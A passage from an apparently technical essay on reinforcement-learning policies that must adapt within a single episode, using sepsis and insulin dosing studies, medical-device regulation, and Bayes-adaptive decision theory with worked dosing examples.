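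The policy saw 21 totals: the amounts of 12 cytokines and two receptors, the counts of five cell types, and measures of infection and tissue damage. It never saw the five numbers that defined the patient. Roughly every half hour of simulated time, it chose a number $a$ between −1 and 1 for each cytokine. If a cell would otherwise have set the cytokine to $x$, the treatment changed it to

$$f(x;a) = \begin{cases} 10^a x & a \le 0 \\ x + 10^a - 1 & a \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

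Choosing −1 therefore cut the value to a tenth, 0 left it alone and 1 added 9.

An episode began 12 hours after the injury and ended when the patient recovered or died, or after 1,000 steps. The reward was 250 points for recovery and −250 for death. Because these rewards came only at the end, the researchers added a smaller reward for each reduction in tissue damage and subtracted a penalty for the amount of treatment.

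The policy was trained for 3,500 episodes on one type of patient, whose untreated mortality was 46 per cent, and then tested on 500 other types for 50 episodes each. Average mortality fell from 46.0 to 0.8 per cent. (The abstract gives the average untreated mortality as 49 per cent.) No patients died in 460 of the 500 types, mortality fell in another 39, and it stayed the same in one.

The policy network had no memory and had trained on one instance instead of many, so it was simpler even than an average policy as defined earlier. Petersen and colleagues call the resulting treatment personalised, but the policy treated patients differently only because their current measurements differed. Estimating the patient's dynamics could have reduced mortality in this simulation by at most another 0.8 percentage points.

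However, the simulation may understate the value of such an estimate. Its five numbers mostly describe how severe the injury and infection are. All patients share the same rules for signalling between cells, and the treatment acts on those rules through the same formula. Yang and colleagues motivate their work with a drug that helps some patients and seriously harms others, but the simulation doesn't vary anything that corresponds directly to that difference.

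The policy also had 12 finely adjustable treatments and frequent measurements, including total tissue damage, which no blood test measures. Knowing the patient's dynamics might be more useful for a policy with two drugs and a blood test every six hours. Petersen and colleagues planned to look for policies that need fewer measurements and use only existing drugs. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, Cockrell, Larie and An (2022) used reinforcement learning to look for combinations of existing drugs that might control severe inflammation.

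### One illness or many days

Nobody can restart a patient's septic shock to try a different drug. Cockrell and An's simulation includes states from which untreated patients always die, although treatment can save some of them. Death is a trap in the strict sense because no later action can recover the lost return. Sepsis therefore satisfies the second premise about as fully as any medical condition could.

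Diabetes is the best counterexample. Patients who depend on insulin need it every day for years, and an ordinary dosing error one afternoon usually has little effect on the following week. In a closed-loop insulin system, also called an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures glucose continuously, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Every day still counts towards the score, but there are so many days that learning about the patient lowers the total only slightly.

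Researchers can therefore test insulin systems in ways that would make no sense for sepsis. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) reports a pilot crossover trial in which each participant used a neural-network controller and an established controller in turn. The established controller used model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the effects of possible doses and chooses the best. Participants spent 86.1 per cent of the time in the target glucose range with the neural network and 87.5 per cent with the established controller, and the neural network needed a sixth of the computation. A crossover trial is informative only if the first treatment has little lasting effect on results during the second, which is roughly what it means for a patient to offer repeated episodes.

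Where mistakes do little harm, researchers have deliberately experimented on individual patients. *Personalized Glucose Management With AI* (2026) describes a study of exercise prompts for people with high blood pressure, in which researchers tried many versions on each person to find the one that worked best. It also notes that such experiments take a long time and that participants must put up with versions that may not suit them.

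Closed-loop systems can adapt to the wearer over days or weeks. The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2022, recalculates its baseline insulin rate from the wearer's recent insulin use at each pod change, about every three days. This is a much smaller change than retraining a neural network, but it uses data from one period with a patient to improve dosing in the next.

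Reinforcement learning for these pumps is at an earlier stage. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) describes the basic design, in which a policy calculates the insulin dose from the current state reported by the sensor and pump. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) describes a controller whose discount factors reflect how an individual's body processes insulin. Its developers tested it on virtual patients who ate without announcing their meals. Setting a discount factor for each person personalises the controller, but doesn't by itself mean that the controller infers the person's dynamics during use.

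The second premise still partly applies to diabetes. Severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, can kill, so a controller can't explore freely even if it has a thousand days to adapt. The single-episode constraint describes the first hours with a new wearer well and matters less after that.

### What the rules say about retraining

Yang and colleagues write that safety concerns rule out further training in some applications, but they cite no regulation. US and EU law both restrict such training without banning it.

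In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for changes that the manufacturer described in advance. The FDA reviews this description, called a predetermined change control plan, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

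Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, a plan should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between patients, so a policy that retrains itself on a patient is not illegal in principle. But the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and it's hard to see how a manufacturer could validate new network weights while a patient is being treated for septic shock.

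The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It classes many medical devices as high-risk systems, and a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

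Both sets of rules concern changes to the approved product. They appear to allow a frozen policy that stores a patient's measurements in memory, because the regulator assessed the memory and how the network uses it as part of that product. The rules therefore give manufacturers a reason to prefer frozen weights, but they don't require a policy that ignores the patient's history.

A better argument against retraining is that one episode provides too little data. Petersen and colleagues found that the same treatment under the same conditions sometimes helps and sometimes harms, and they needed 3,500 episodes to train a policy for one type of patient. A hospital has one episode with each patient, so a policy that changed thousands of weights in response to that episode's rewards would mostly be fitting noise. This objection is much weaker against a method that adjusts one or two numbers, such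 as an estimate of insulin sensitivity.

### Late and missing rewards

The most important outcome in sepsis is whether the patient survives, which doctors don't know until the end. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe clinically meaningful outcomes as "sparse, delayed, and difficult to explicitly specify". They add that ordinary measurements such as blood pressure often fail to capture broader aspects of a patient's progress, including the response to treatment. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020) reviews an early sepsis policy that received its only reward at the end of each recorded case.

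Other researchers build a substitute reward from measurements available sooner. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a rule for deciding when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. Their reward for each hour of treatment combined hospital mortality with changes in blood pressure, lactate, an organ-failure score and the dose of norepinephrine, the blood-pressure drug patients were already receiving. All of these except mortality are available during treatment.

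A substitute reward can favour a plan that makes the real outcome worse. Cockrell and An's genetic algorithm scored each plan by the patient's oxygen deficit and level of infection 12 hours after the final stage. The plan with the best score had a single 12-hour stage, and it raised the eventual risk of death from 82 to 95 per cent. The patients had probably improved by the time they were scored, then deteriorated later.

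The lack of a reward signal at the bedside is mainly a problem for methods like MAML, which use rewards to adapt, because methods that estimate dynamics from transitions don't need one. It is also less of a problem in some areas of medicine, such as diabetes, where a glucose sensor gives a useful but incomplete measure of success every few minutes.

A hospital that can't calculate the reward may also be unable to run the policy. Petersen and colleagues' intermediate reward depended on total tissue damage, which doctors can't measure directly, and their policy took tissue damage as an input.

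### Do simulators and records cover real patients?

Cockrell and An tested their eight-stage plan on 8,291 types of simulated patient. These were all the combinations of the five numbers for which untreated mortality was between 1 and 99 per cent. The test covers the simulation thoroughly, but it doesn't show how well the simulation represents real patients.

The simulation reproduces the general course of sepsis and the failure of several past drug trials. Cockrell and An argue that anyone who cannot control the simulation cannot expect to control the human immune system, which is more complex. They accept that success in the simulation doesn't guarantee success in patients. Petersen and colleagues' 0.8 per cent mortality is therefore a result about a model and does not predict mortality in a hospital.

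Medical records describe real patients and show which measurements belong to the same person, information that a method like SEPT requires. But they include only the treatments that doctors chose. Petersen and colleagues note that a policy trained on records can't discover a treatment nobody has tried, whereas a policy trained in a simulator can try anything.

Records also reflect local habits. At the California hospitals whose records Kalimouttou and colleagues used for training, doctors typically started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute. At a group of Pennsylvania hospitals, they waited until 0.6. A policy trained on the California records would have had few examples of patients who reached the higher dose without vasopressin.

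A policy can perform worse on a new set of patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes an insulin policy trained on the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 test patients from the same source, its estimated reward was 1.29 points higher than the clinicians'. On 649 patients from an outside source, the advantage was only 0.39 points. The original records evidently didn't represent everything that mattered in the second group.

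Combining patient records with a physiological model may help. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) combined reinforcement learning with a mechanistic model of the body to personalise sepsis treatment. A physiological model can supply structure that records lack, but only if its equations are right for the patient.

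### Insulin titration in hospital

The most rigorous recent test of automated treatment in this area is *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. An AI system recommended insulin doses for 75 of them, and senior physicians with more than ten years' experience chose doses for the other 74.

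Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6 per cent in the physicians' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to call the system noninferior if the interval stayed above −6, which it did. The interval also included zero, so the trial did not show that the system was better than the physicians. No patient in either group had a glucose reading below 40 milligrams per decilitre, one of the trial's criteria for severe hypoglycaemia.

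It is less clear whether this is evidence for reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues call the system AI-based and its algorithms personalised. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, describes it as driven by machine learning and warns that "AI-assisted" covers several quite different technologies. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* (2025) does describe a reinforcement-learning system for type 2 diabetes, which learned to adjust insulin by interacting with a model of patients.

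The trial also can't show whether the system adapts to a patient's dynamics. The system recalculated the dose each day from the patient's records. It might have estimated how strongly the patient responded to insulin, or just applied one fixed rule to the latest readings. Comparing the system with physicians can't show which it did. Researchers would need to compare it with a version that could not use earlier doses and responses.

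The trial's design is nonetheless close to a single-episode problem with a probe. All patients received insulin for a full day under a regimen set by endocrinologists before the system made its first recommendation. The primary result covered the next five days, but a strict single-episode test would also count the first day.

The trial is also an unusually clear case of a score without a reward signal. A continuous sensor recorded the time each patient spent in the target range, but the physicians did not use its data to make treatment decisions. The hospitals instead based doses on finger-prick readings taken before meals and at bedtime. The score was withheld because of the trial's design, and a hospital could easily have made it available.

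Physicians reviewed every recommendation from the system and could change the dose. This safeguard weakens the claim that a policy's first mistake will harm the patient. They accepted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9 per cent). The recommendations may have been good, or the physicians may have become used to approving them, and the acceptance rate alone can't show which. An override helps only when the physician notices the error in time, which may be hard because the physician sees the same early measurements as the policy.

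### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues' study is much larger than the insulin trial but relies entirely on past records. They trained their rule on 3,608 patients from five hospitals and tested it on several datasets, including 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. For each hour, the rule used 14 measurements that changed over time, and fixed facts such as age and weight, to recommend either starting vasopressin or waiting.

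The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the outside patients, while their doctors did so in 31 per cent. It also tended to start the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions matched the rule's recommendations, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

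This is a fixed policy applied to observed states. It doesn't estimate how a particular patient will respond to vasopressin, and it could hardly learn this from the patient, who hasn't yet received the drug when it decides whether to start treatment. It also doesn't choose later doses or decide when to stop, though an observed response would be most useful for those decisions.

The inputs to Kalimouttou and colleagues' policy may still carry information about the patient's dynamics. The four most important were the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level. A patient who still has low blood pressure on a high dose of norepinephrine has already shown a weak response to that drug. Ordinary clinical measurements can thus partly substitute for a dynamics estimate. They didn't test whether a longer history would add anything.

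The main weakness is the evaluation. To estimate how a new policy would have performed from cases that doctors treated in their own way, the researchers used weighted importance sampling. In its standard form, it estimates the policy's return as

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\mu(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)},$$

where $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ gives the estimated probability that doctors would take each action. The weight $w_i$ is large when the patient's treatment looks like something the new policy would have done. If the policy always picks a single action, one disagreement with the doctor is enough to make the weight zero.

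Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and the doctors also gave it, the two starting times fell in the same hour for only 338, or 14 per cent. An estimate of this kind can depend heavily on a small, unrepresentative group. In the 628 California patients set aside for testing, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

The mortality result lost statistical significance when the researchers grouped the data into two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. The records did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of agreeing with the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45 per cent.

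Randomised trials have found much smaller effects from the drug. *ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide to interpreting AI studies for clinicians, cites a relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. It urges caution about the larger benefit in the reinforcement-learning study, though it says better timing could explain some of the difference. In CHEST Physician's article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said the reinforcement-learning study doesn't show that the method is better than clinicians at these decisions.

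*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (2025) describes a prospective trial, now under way in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, that compares two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin, one four times as high as the other. The hospitals switch between the thresholds over time, since no patient can go through the same septic shock twice. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support earlier treatment, but it won't show that the learned rule is better than a simple threshold. Kalimouttou and colleagues plan to use their model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

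Weak evaluation is a wider problem in this field. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work on learning from medical records often used procedures that could overfit the policy and give inaccurate estimates of its performance. For single-episode adaptation in particular, neither the insulin trial nor the vasopressin study compared a policy that estimates the patient's dynamics with an otherwise identical policy that doesn't, so their results don't show how much such an estimate helps a real patient.

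### Aircraft, road vehicles and field robots

The same premises apply unevenly outside medicine. The table gives a rough assessment of three cases.

| Premise | Damaged aircraft | Road vehicle | Field robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden differences show early | Usually, once the controls move | Often, but some only during hard braking or turning | Usually, once the robot moves or lifts something |
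| One attempt, with irreversible harm | Yes | A crash is irreversible, but most trips end safely | Depends on whether someone can rescue or repair it |
| No retraining on the instance | Very little time for it | Impractical during an emergency, possible between trips | Often possible between runs |
| Reward late or unavailable | Mostly no | Mostly no | Sometimes |
| Training covers the variation | Doubtful for unusual damage | Good for common conditions | Good for load and friction, poor for mud or breakage |

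The one-episode limit applies most clearly to a damaged aircraft. The damage creates a new instance in mid-flight, and the crew cannot land, study the problem and try again. Rewards are less of a problem than in sepsis, because sensors continuously measure how far the aircraft is from its intended attitude and path. The weak assumption is that the training instances cover the new one. Engineers can simulate a jammed rudder or the loss of part of a wing, but the next accident may combine failures in a way that no training instance did. Engineers also have reason to be cautious about changing a controller in flight, because adaptive flight control has been involved in accidents.

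Whether a car's controller must adapt within a single episode depends on which hidden property matters. The car's mass may stay nearly constant throughout a trip, and its brakes will be much the same tomorrow, so the controller can learn about both over many journeys. But the car may hit ice without warning and have only a second or two to respond, and the friction will change again a few metres further on. A single instance with a fixed $z$ is then a poor model of the whole trip, even though the first skid, like a mistake in treating a patient, can be fatal.

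Field robots are the most varied group. A farm robot that gets stuck can wait for someone to pull it out and retrain it, but a robot inside a collapsed building may have no such help. The motion of legged robots and drones often reveals a new load or a loss of grip within moments, and designers can vary both in simulation. For these machines, limited computing time is often a stronger reason to freeze the policy than any rule against retraining.

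## The best return possible in one episode

A policy applied to a new patient, aircraft or robot has to learn the new dynamics during the same episode in which its return is measured. It therefore usually gets a lower return than an oracle policy, which is given the hidden parameter $z$. The gap depends on how quickly the transitions reveal $z$ and on how much reward the policy must give up to observe informative transitions. Bayesian statistics exactly defines the highest expected return that any policy can reach without access to $z$.

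### Updating a belief about the dynamics

Before the episode starts, the program's belief $b_0(z)$ is the prior, which gives the probability of each value of $z$ in the family. When action $a_t$ takes the instance from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(z) = \frac{b_t(z)\,T_z(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{z'} b_t(z')\,T_{z'}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} .$$

The numerator multiplies the old probability of $z$ by the probability that an instance with that $z$ would have produced the transition. The denominator rescales the results so they sum to one. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule with an extra factor for the observed reward, which provides further information if rewards also differ between instances.

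Suppose a patient is equally likely to be type A or type B, and a blood response occurs in 80 per cent of type A patients and 20 per cent of type B. Seeing the response once multiplies the odds of type A by four, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Seeing it again raises the probability to 0.94, but if the response is absent the second time, the probability returns to 0.5.

A transition that is equally likely under every $z$ leaves the belief unchanged, so some actions give the program no information about $z$. A value of $z$ with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the program observes. As long as $z$ is fixed, the current state and the belief contain everything in the history that matters for future decisions.

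### The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process

Because the state and the belief are sufficient, the program can treat the pair $(s, b)$ as the state of a new, fully observed problem. Researchers call this problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. To predict the next state, it averages the dynamics over the belief:

$$P(s' \mid s,b,a) = \sum_z b(z)\,T_z(s' \mid s,a).$$

Once $s'$ is known, Bayes' rule determines the next belief $b'$. With $n$ steps left, the highest expected return is

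$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\left[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V_{n-1}(s',b')\,\right], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

The best policy is the Bayes-optimal policy. The formula has no separate bonus for exploring. Information has value only through $V_{n-1}(s',b')$, because a more precise belief allows better choices later. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) explains that the policy explores only as far as this raises the return within the time available. An action may therefore be worth taking for its information at the start of an episode but not near the end.

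The Bayes-optimal return is at least as high as the return of the best average policy, because a policy can have access to a belief without using it. It can't exceed the average over $z$ of the best return for each instance, because no policy beats the optimal one on any instance. This upper limit assumes a perfect oracle, so a trained oracle policy's average return may be below it.

Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate the gap with a small grid in which the program has to find a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the possible squares without revisiting those it has checked. Posterior sampling, the strategy PEARL uses, guesses a square, walks there and guesses again if it was wrong. With repeated episodes of 15 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy matched the return of a policy that was given the goal by the second episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. In the first episode,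 the only one the single-episode constraint allows, even the Bayes-optimal policy fell short of that return. The hidden quantity in this example is the goal rather than the dynamics, but the belief plays the same role.

### Ten doses for two types of patient

A dosing problem shows how the best return depends on the available information. A patient will receive ten doses and is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each dose of drug A adds 1 to the score if the patient is type A and subtracts 1 if the patient is type B. Drug B does the reverse. The doses have no lasting effects, and late doses count as much as early ones. The program doesn't see the score, but it may see a response that indicates the patient's type.

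An oracle gives the right drug every time and scores 10. A policy that always gives the same drug scores $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-10) = 0$ on average. If one dose of either drug reveals the type, the first dose is a guess with an expected value of 0 and the other nine are right, so the best policy scores 9 on average.

Now suppose that the response to each dose, whichever drug it is, indicates the correct type with probability 0.8. One plan is to give three doses of a fixed drug, decide by majority and keep to that decision. The three doses contribute 0 on average. The majority is right with probability

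$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896,$$

so each later dose is worth $0.896 - 0.104 = 0.792$, and seven of them give about 5.5. No other number of trial doses does better: committing after one dose gives 5.4 and after five gives 4.4.

A better policy gives whichever drug currently looks more likely to be right, and keeps updating. The table shows its expected score.

| Dose | Chance that the drug is right | Expected score per dose |
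|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.896 | 0.792 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.942 | 0.884 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The total is $2(0.600 + 0.792 + 0.884 + 0.933) + 0.961$, or about 7.4. The chances rise only every second dose because a second response either agrees with the first, which doesn't change the choice, or cancels it, which leaves no reason to prefer either drug. This policy beats the three-dose plan because it uses early responses at once and can still switch drugs after the fourth dose. It is Bayes-optimal here because both drugs are equally informative, so giving the less likely one gains nothing.

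That changes if the doses reveal nothing and the only way to identify the type is a separate test that takes the place of one dose. A policy that never tests scores 0 on average. A policy that tests first scores 0 on that step and 9 over the rest of the episode. A program that looks only one step ahead has no reason to test, because the test and both drugs have an immediate expected value of 0. If the test caused even slight discomfort, the program would choose a drug instead.

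If the separate test is right only 80 per cent of the time, the best plan is to repeat it until one type leads by two results, or by one result once only five steps remain. This plan, found by working backwards through the formula for $V_n$, scores about 6.3, compared with 7.4 when the doses themselves were equally informative, because each test takes the place of a dose.

### When a wrong first dose ends the episode

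We can add a safe drug to the case in which one dose reveals the type. The safe drug is worth 0.5 per dose to every patient and reveals nothing about their type. Ten safe doses score 5. Trying one of the other drugs first still scores 9 on average, because a right guess leads to 10 and a wrong one to $-1 + 9 = 8$, so the program should ignore the safe drug.

But suppose a wrong first dose of drug A or B ends the episode with a loss of $L$, as a fatal reaction would. Trying a drug is now worth

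$$\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-L) = 5 - \tfrac{L}{2},$$

which is less than 5 for any positive $L$, so it never pays. Waiting doesn't help either. After $k$ safe doses, trying a drug brings the total to $0.5k + \tfrac12(10-k) - \tfrac{L}{2}$, which is again $5 - L/2$.

The oracle still scores 10, but the best possible policy now scores only 5. A better estimation method would not close this gap, because the agent can get the information only by taking the risk. A harmless test would raise the score from 5 to 9.

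If the program has reason to think that a drug is right with probability $p$, trying it pays when $10p - (1-p)L > 5$, or

$$p > \frac{5+L}{10+L}.$$

With $L = 10$ the program needs 75 per cent confidence, and with $L = 90$ it needs 95 per cent. The result also depends on the value of the safe drug. If that were only 0.3 per dose, trying a drug at even odds would be worthwhile for any loss below 4.

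### Why the best policy is hard to find

The dosing problem is easy to solve because a single whole number, the lead of one type over the other, describes the belief. Larger families are much harder to solve. Theorists call them latent Markov decision processes and usually study them with a finite number $M$ of instances.

Computing the exact Bayes-optimal policy is PSPACE-hard even when all $M$ instances are fully known, a result that Kwon and colleagues credit to Steimle and colleagues. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody has found a fast general method for any of them. Finding the best policy that uses no memory is NP-hard, but if rewards are never negative, that policy earns at least $1/M$ of the Bayes-optimal return. In the dosing problem, if a wrong dose scores 0 instead of $-1$, always giving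 the same drug earns 5 points, compared with the oracle's 10.

These results describe the worst case. Approximate planning remains practical when there are only a few instances, although the running time of point-based value iteration, the standard method that Kwon and colleagues cite, grows exponentially with $M$. In their experiments they used a shortcut, Q-MDP, which values each action as though $z$ would become known immediately afterwards. It performed well on randomly generated families of seven instances, where almost any action reveals something about the instance. It would not help in the separate-test problem, where it would value a blind dose and a test equally, at 9 points each, because it assumes that $z$ will become known after either one.

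Kwon and colleagues' own hardness theorem concerns training. For some families with $S$ states and $A$ actions, a learner that starts without knowing the dynamics needs on the order of

$$\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^{M}\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Their proof builds a kind of combination lock. Only one sequence of $M$ actions ever earns a reward, and only in one of the $M$ instances. The other instances are arranged so that all wrong sequences produce the same pattern of observations, and the learner can do no better than cross them off one at a time. With ten actions and six instances, there are a million sequences.

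The barrier applies to training, not to the return a trained policy can earn in its one test episode. It disappears if the learner finds out at the end of each training episode which instance it was in. Kwon and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially, provided that the learner has a good enough planner. A simulator can supply this label because the designer chose $z$, but hospital records don't provide it if they only mark where one patient's data end and the next patient's begin.

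Learning is also easier when the instances are easy to tell apart. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, assume that for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two instances differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. The history then identifies the instance, with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$, after about

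$$H_\star \approx \frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

steps, up to a constant. They also prove that if episodes are much shorter than this, no algorithm can learn every such family from a polynomial number of samples.

The required episode length grows only with the logarithm of the number of instances, but it quadruples when $\delta$ is halved. In the dosing problem, responses that are right 80 per cent of the time correspond to $\delta = 0.6$. At 55 per cent, $\delta$ would be 0.1 and identification would take roughly 36 times as long. The policy that always gives the drug more likely to be correct would then score about 1.5 over ten doses instead of 7.4.

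The assumption that every action is informative is strong, and it does not hold in the separate-test problem. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) describes recent algorithms that do not need this assumption, but they require a small, constant number of instances with similar transition dynamics. They are therefore of limited help when the instances differ in their dynamics.

### How much memory helps under domain randomisation

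In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyse domain randomisation for policies with memory. Ideally, domain randomisation produces the policy that uses its full history to achieve the highest average return over $M$ equally likely simulated instances, which is the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. They examine how far this policy's return can fall below the oracle's on the real instance.

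They assume that the real instance is one of the $M$ in the simulator, and that from any state the program can reach any other in an expected $D$ steps or fewer. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the worst possible shortfall in an episode of $H$ steps is $H$. Under these assumptions, they prove that

$$\text{shortfall} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

Ignoring the logarithm, making an episode four times as long at most doubles the bound on the total shortfall, so the bound on the shortfall per step at least halves. If each pair of instances also differs clearly in at least one state and action, the total shortfall grows only as a power of $\log H$. For a policy without memory, it can grow in proportion to $H$, as it does for a fixed drug in the dosing problem.

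The argument does not require a description of the trained policy. Chen, Hu and colleagues construct a simpler policy that loses at most $C$ on every instance. The trained policy has at least as high an average return as the simpler policy, so its losses over all $M$ instances add up to at most $MC$. Because none of those losses can be negative, its loss on any one instance, including the real one, is at most $MC$.

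The theorem gives little practical assurance for the short episodes in this field. With five instances, $D = 10$ and 1,000 steps, the expression inside the bound is about 10,000, ten times the largest possible shortfall. Even with a constant of 1, the bound wouldn't drop below $H$ until episodes had about 170,000 steps, and Yang and colleagues' navigation episodes had at most 50. The theorem is still good evidence that memory helps in the long run, and the matching lower bound, of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, shows that some loss is unavoidable in the worst case.

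The assumption that the program can always get back to any state fails in medicine. Chen, Hu and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. The program's first action sends it through one of $M$ doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, the others lead to no reward, and the program can't go back. The right door depends only on the hidden instance, so the program chooses wrongly with probability $1 - 1/M$ and loses almost the whole return. Even the Bayes-optimal policy can't avoid this loss, as in the dosing problem with a fatal first dose.

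### Exploration where traps exist

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves the danger of a policy that needs no prior and eventually learns to act well in any environment. The paper considers a single unending run with no resets. It calls a policy asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the policy's expected future return approaches the best possible from its current situation. Earlier mistakes don't count against the policy, so one that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as possible inside the trap.

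They assume that the true environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any event that the program always remains able to cause will happen with probability 1. The program will therefore eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which they call being incapacitated.

The proof relies on such a policy having to try everything repeatedly. Suppose it stopped trying some dangerous course of action after 50 attempts. Some computable environment looks exactly the same up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. A policy that never makes that attempt would not be optimal there, so an optimal policy has to keep trying. If each attempt carries at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 500 is below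 1 per cent.

The theorem doesn't condemn the Bayes-optimal policy, because that policy isn't asymptotically optimal in this sense. It can decide that further exploration isn't worth the cost. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of one half that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9 and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the uncertain action at the first step is worth

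$$0.25(1) + 0.75(0.9)(0.5) = 0.5875,$$

which beats the 0.5 from playing safe. If the program tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the change will never come rises to $102/103$. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the Bayes-optimal policy stops.

A program has even less reason to try everything when the episode has a fixed length, because the episode will end before it can use most of what it might discover. Its prior lets it avoid a dangerous action without trying it, but its safety may then depend on the prior being right.

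### If the prior is wrong

The Bayes-optimal return is the best possible only for a given prior, which is the main objection to using it as a standard. A trained policy's prior comes from how often each kind of instance appeared in training, and Beck and colleagues warn that later instances may not match. The objection is weaker when the prior describes a real population. If a hospital has good data on how common each type of patient is, the prior can be measured, and the Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest average return over the hospital's patients. For a damaged aircraft, there is no population of similar accidents to count, so the prior is an engineer's judgement.

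Wrong proportions often do limited harm if mistakes are reversible. Suppose the program starts out 95 per cent sure that a patient is type A, but the patient is type B. The odds of type A start at 19 to 1, and each response that points to B divides them by four. Once responses pointing to B outnumber those pointing to A by three, the program switches to the right drug.

If the first dose can be fatal, the program may have no chance to correct the same error. When $L = 10$, a program that assigns a 95 per cent probability to drug A being right gives it at once, because the threshold is only 75 per cent. Its expected score is $0.95(10) - 0.05(10) = 9$. If the patients are in fact evenly split, it scores 0 on average, while the safe drug would have scored 5.

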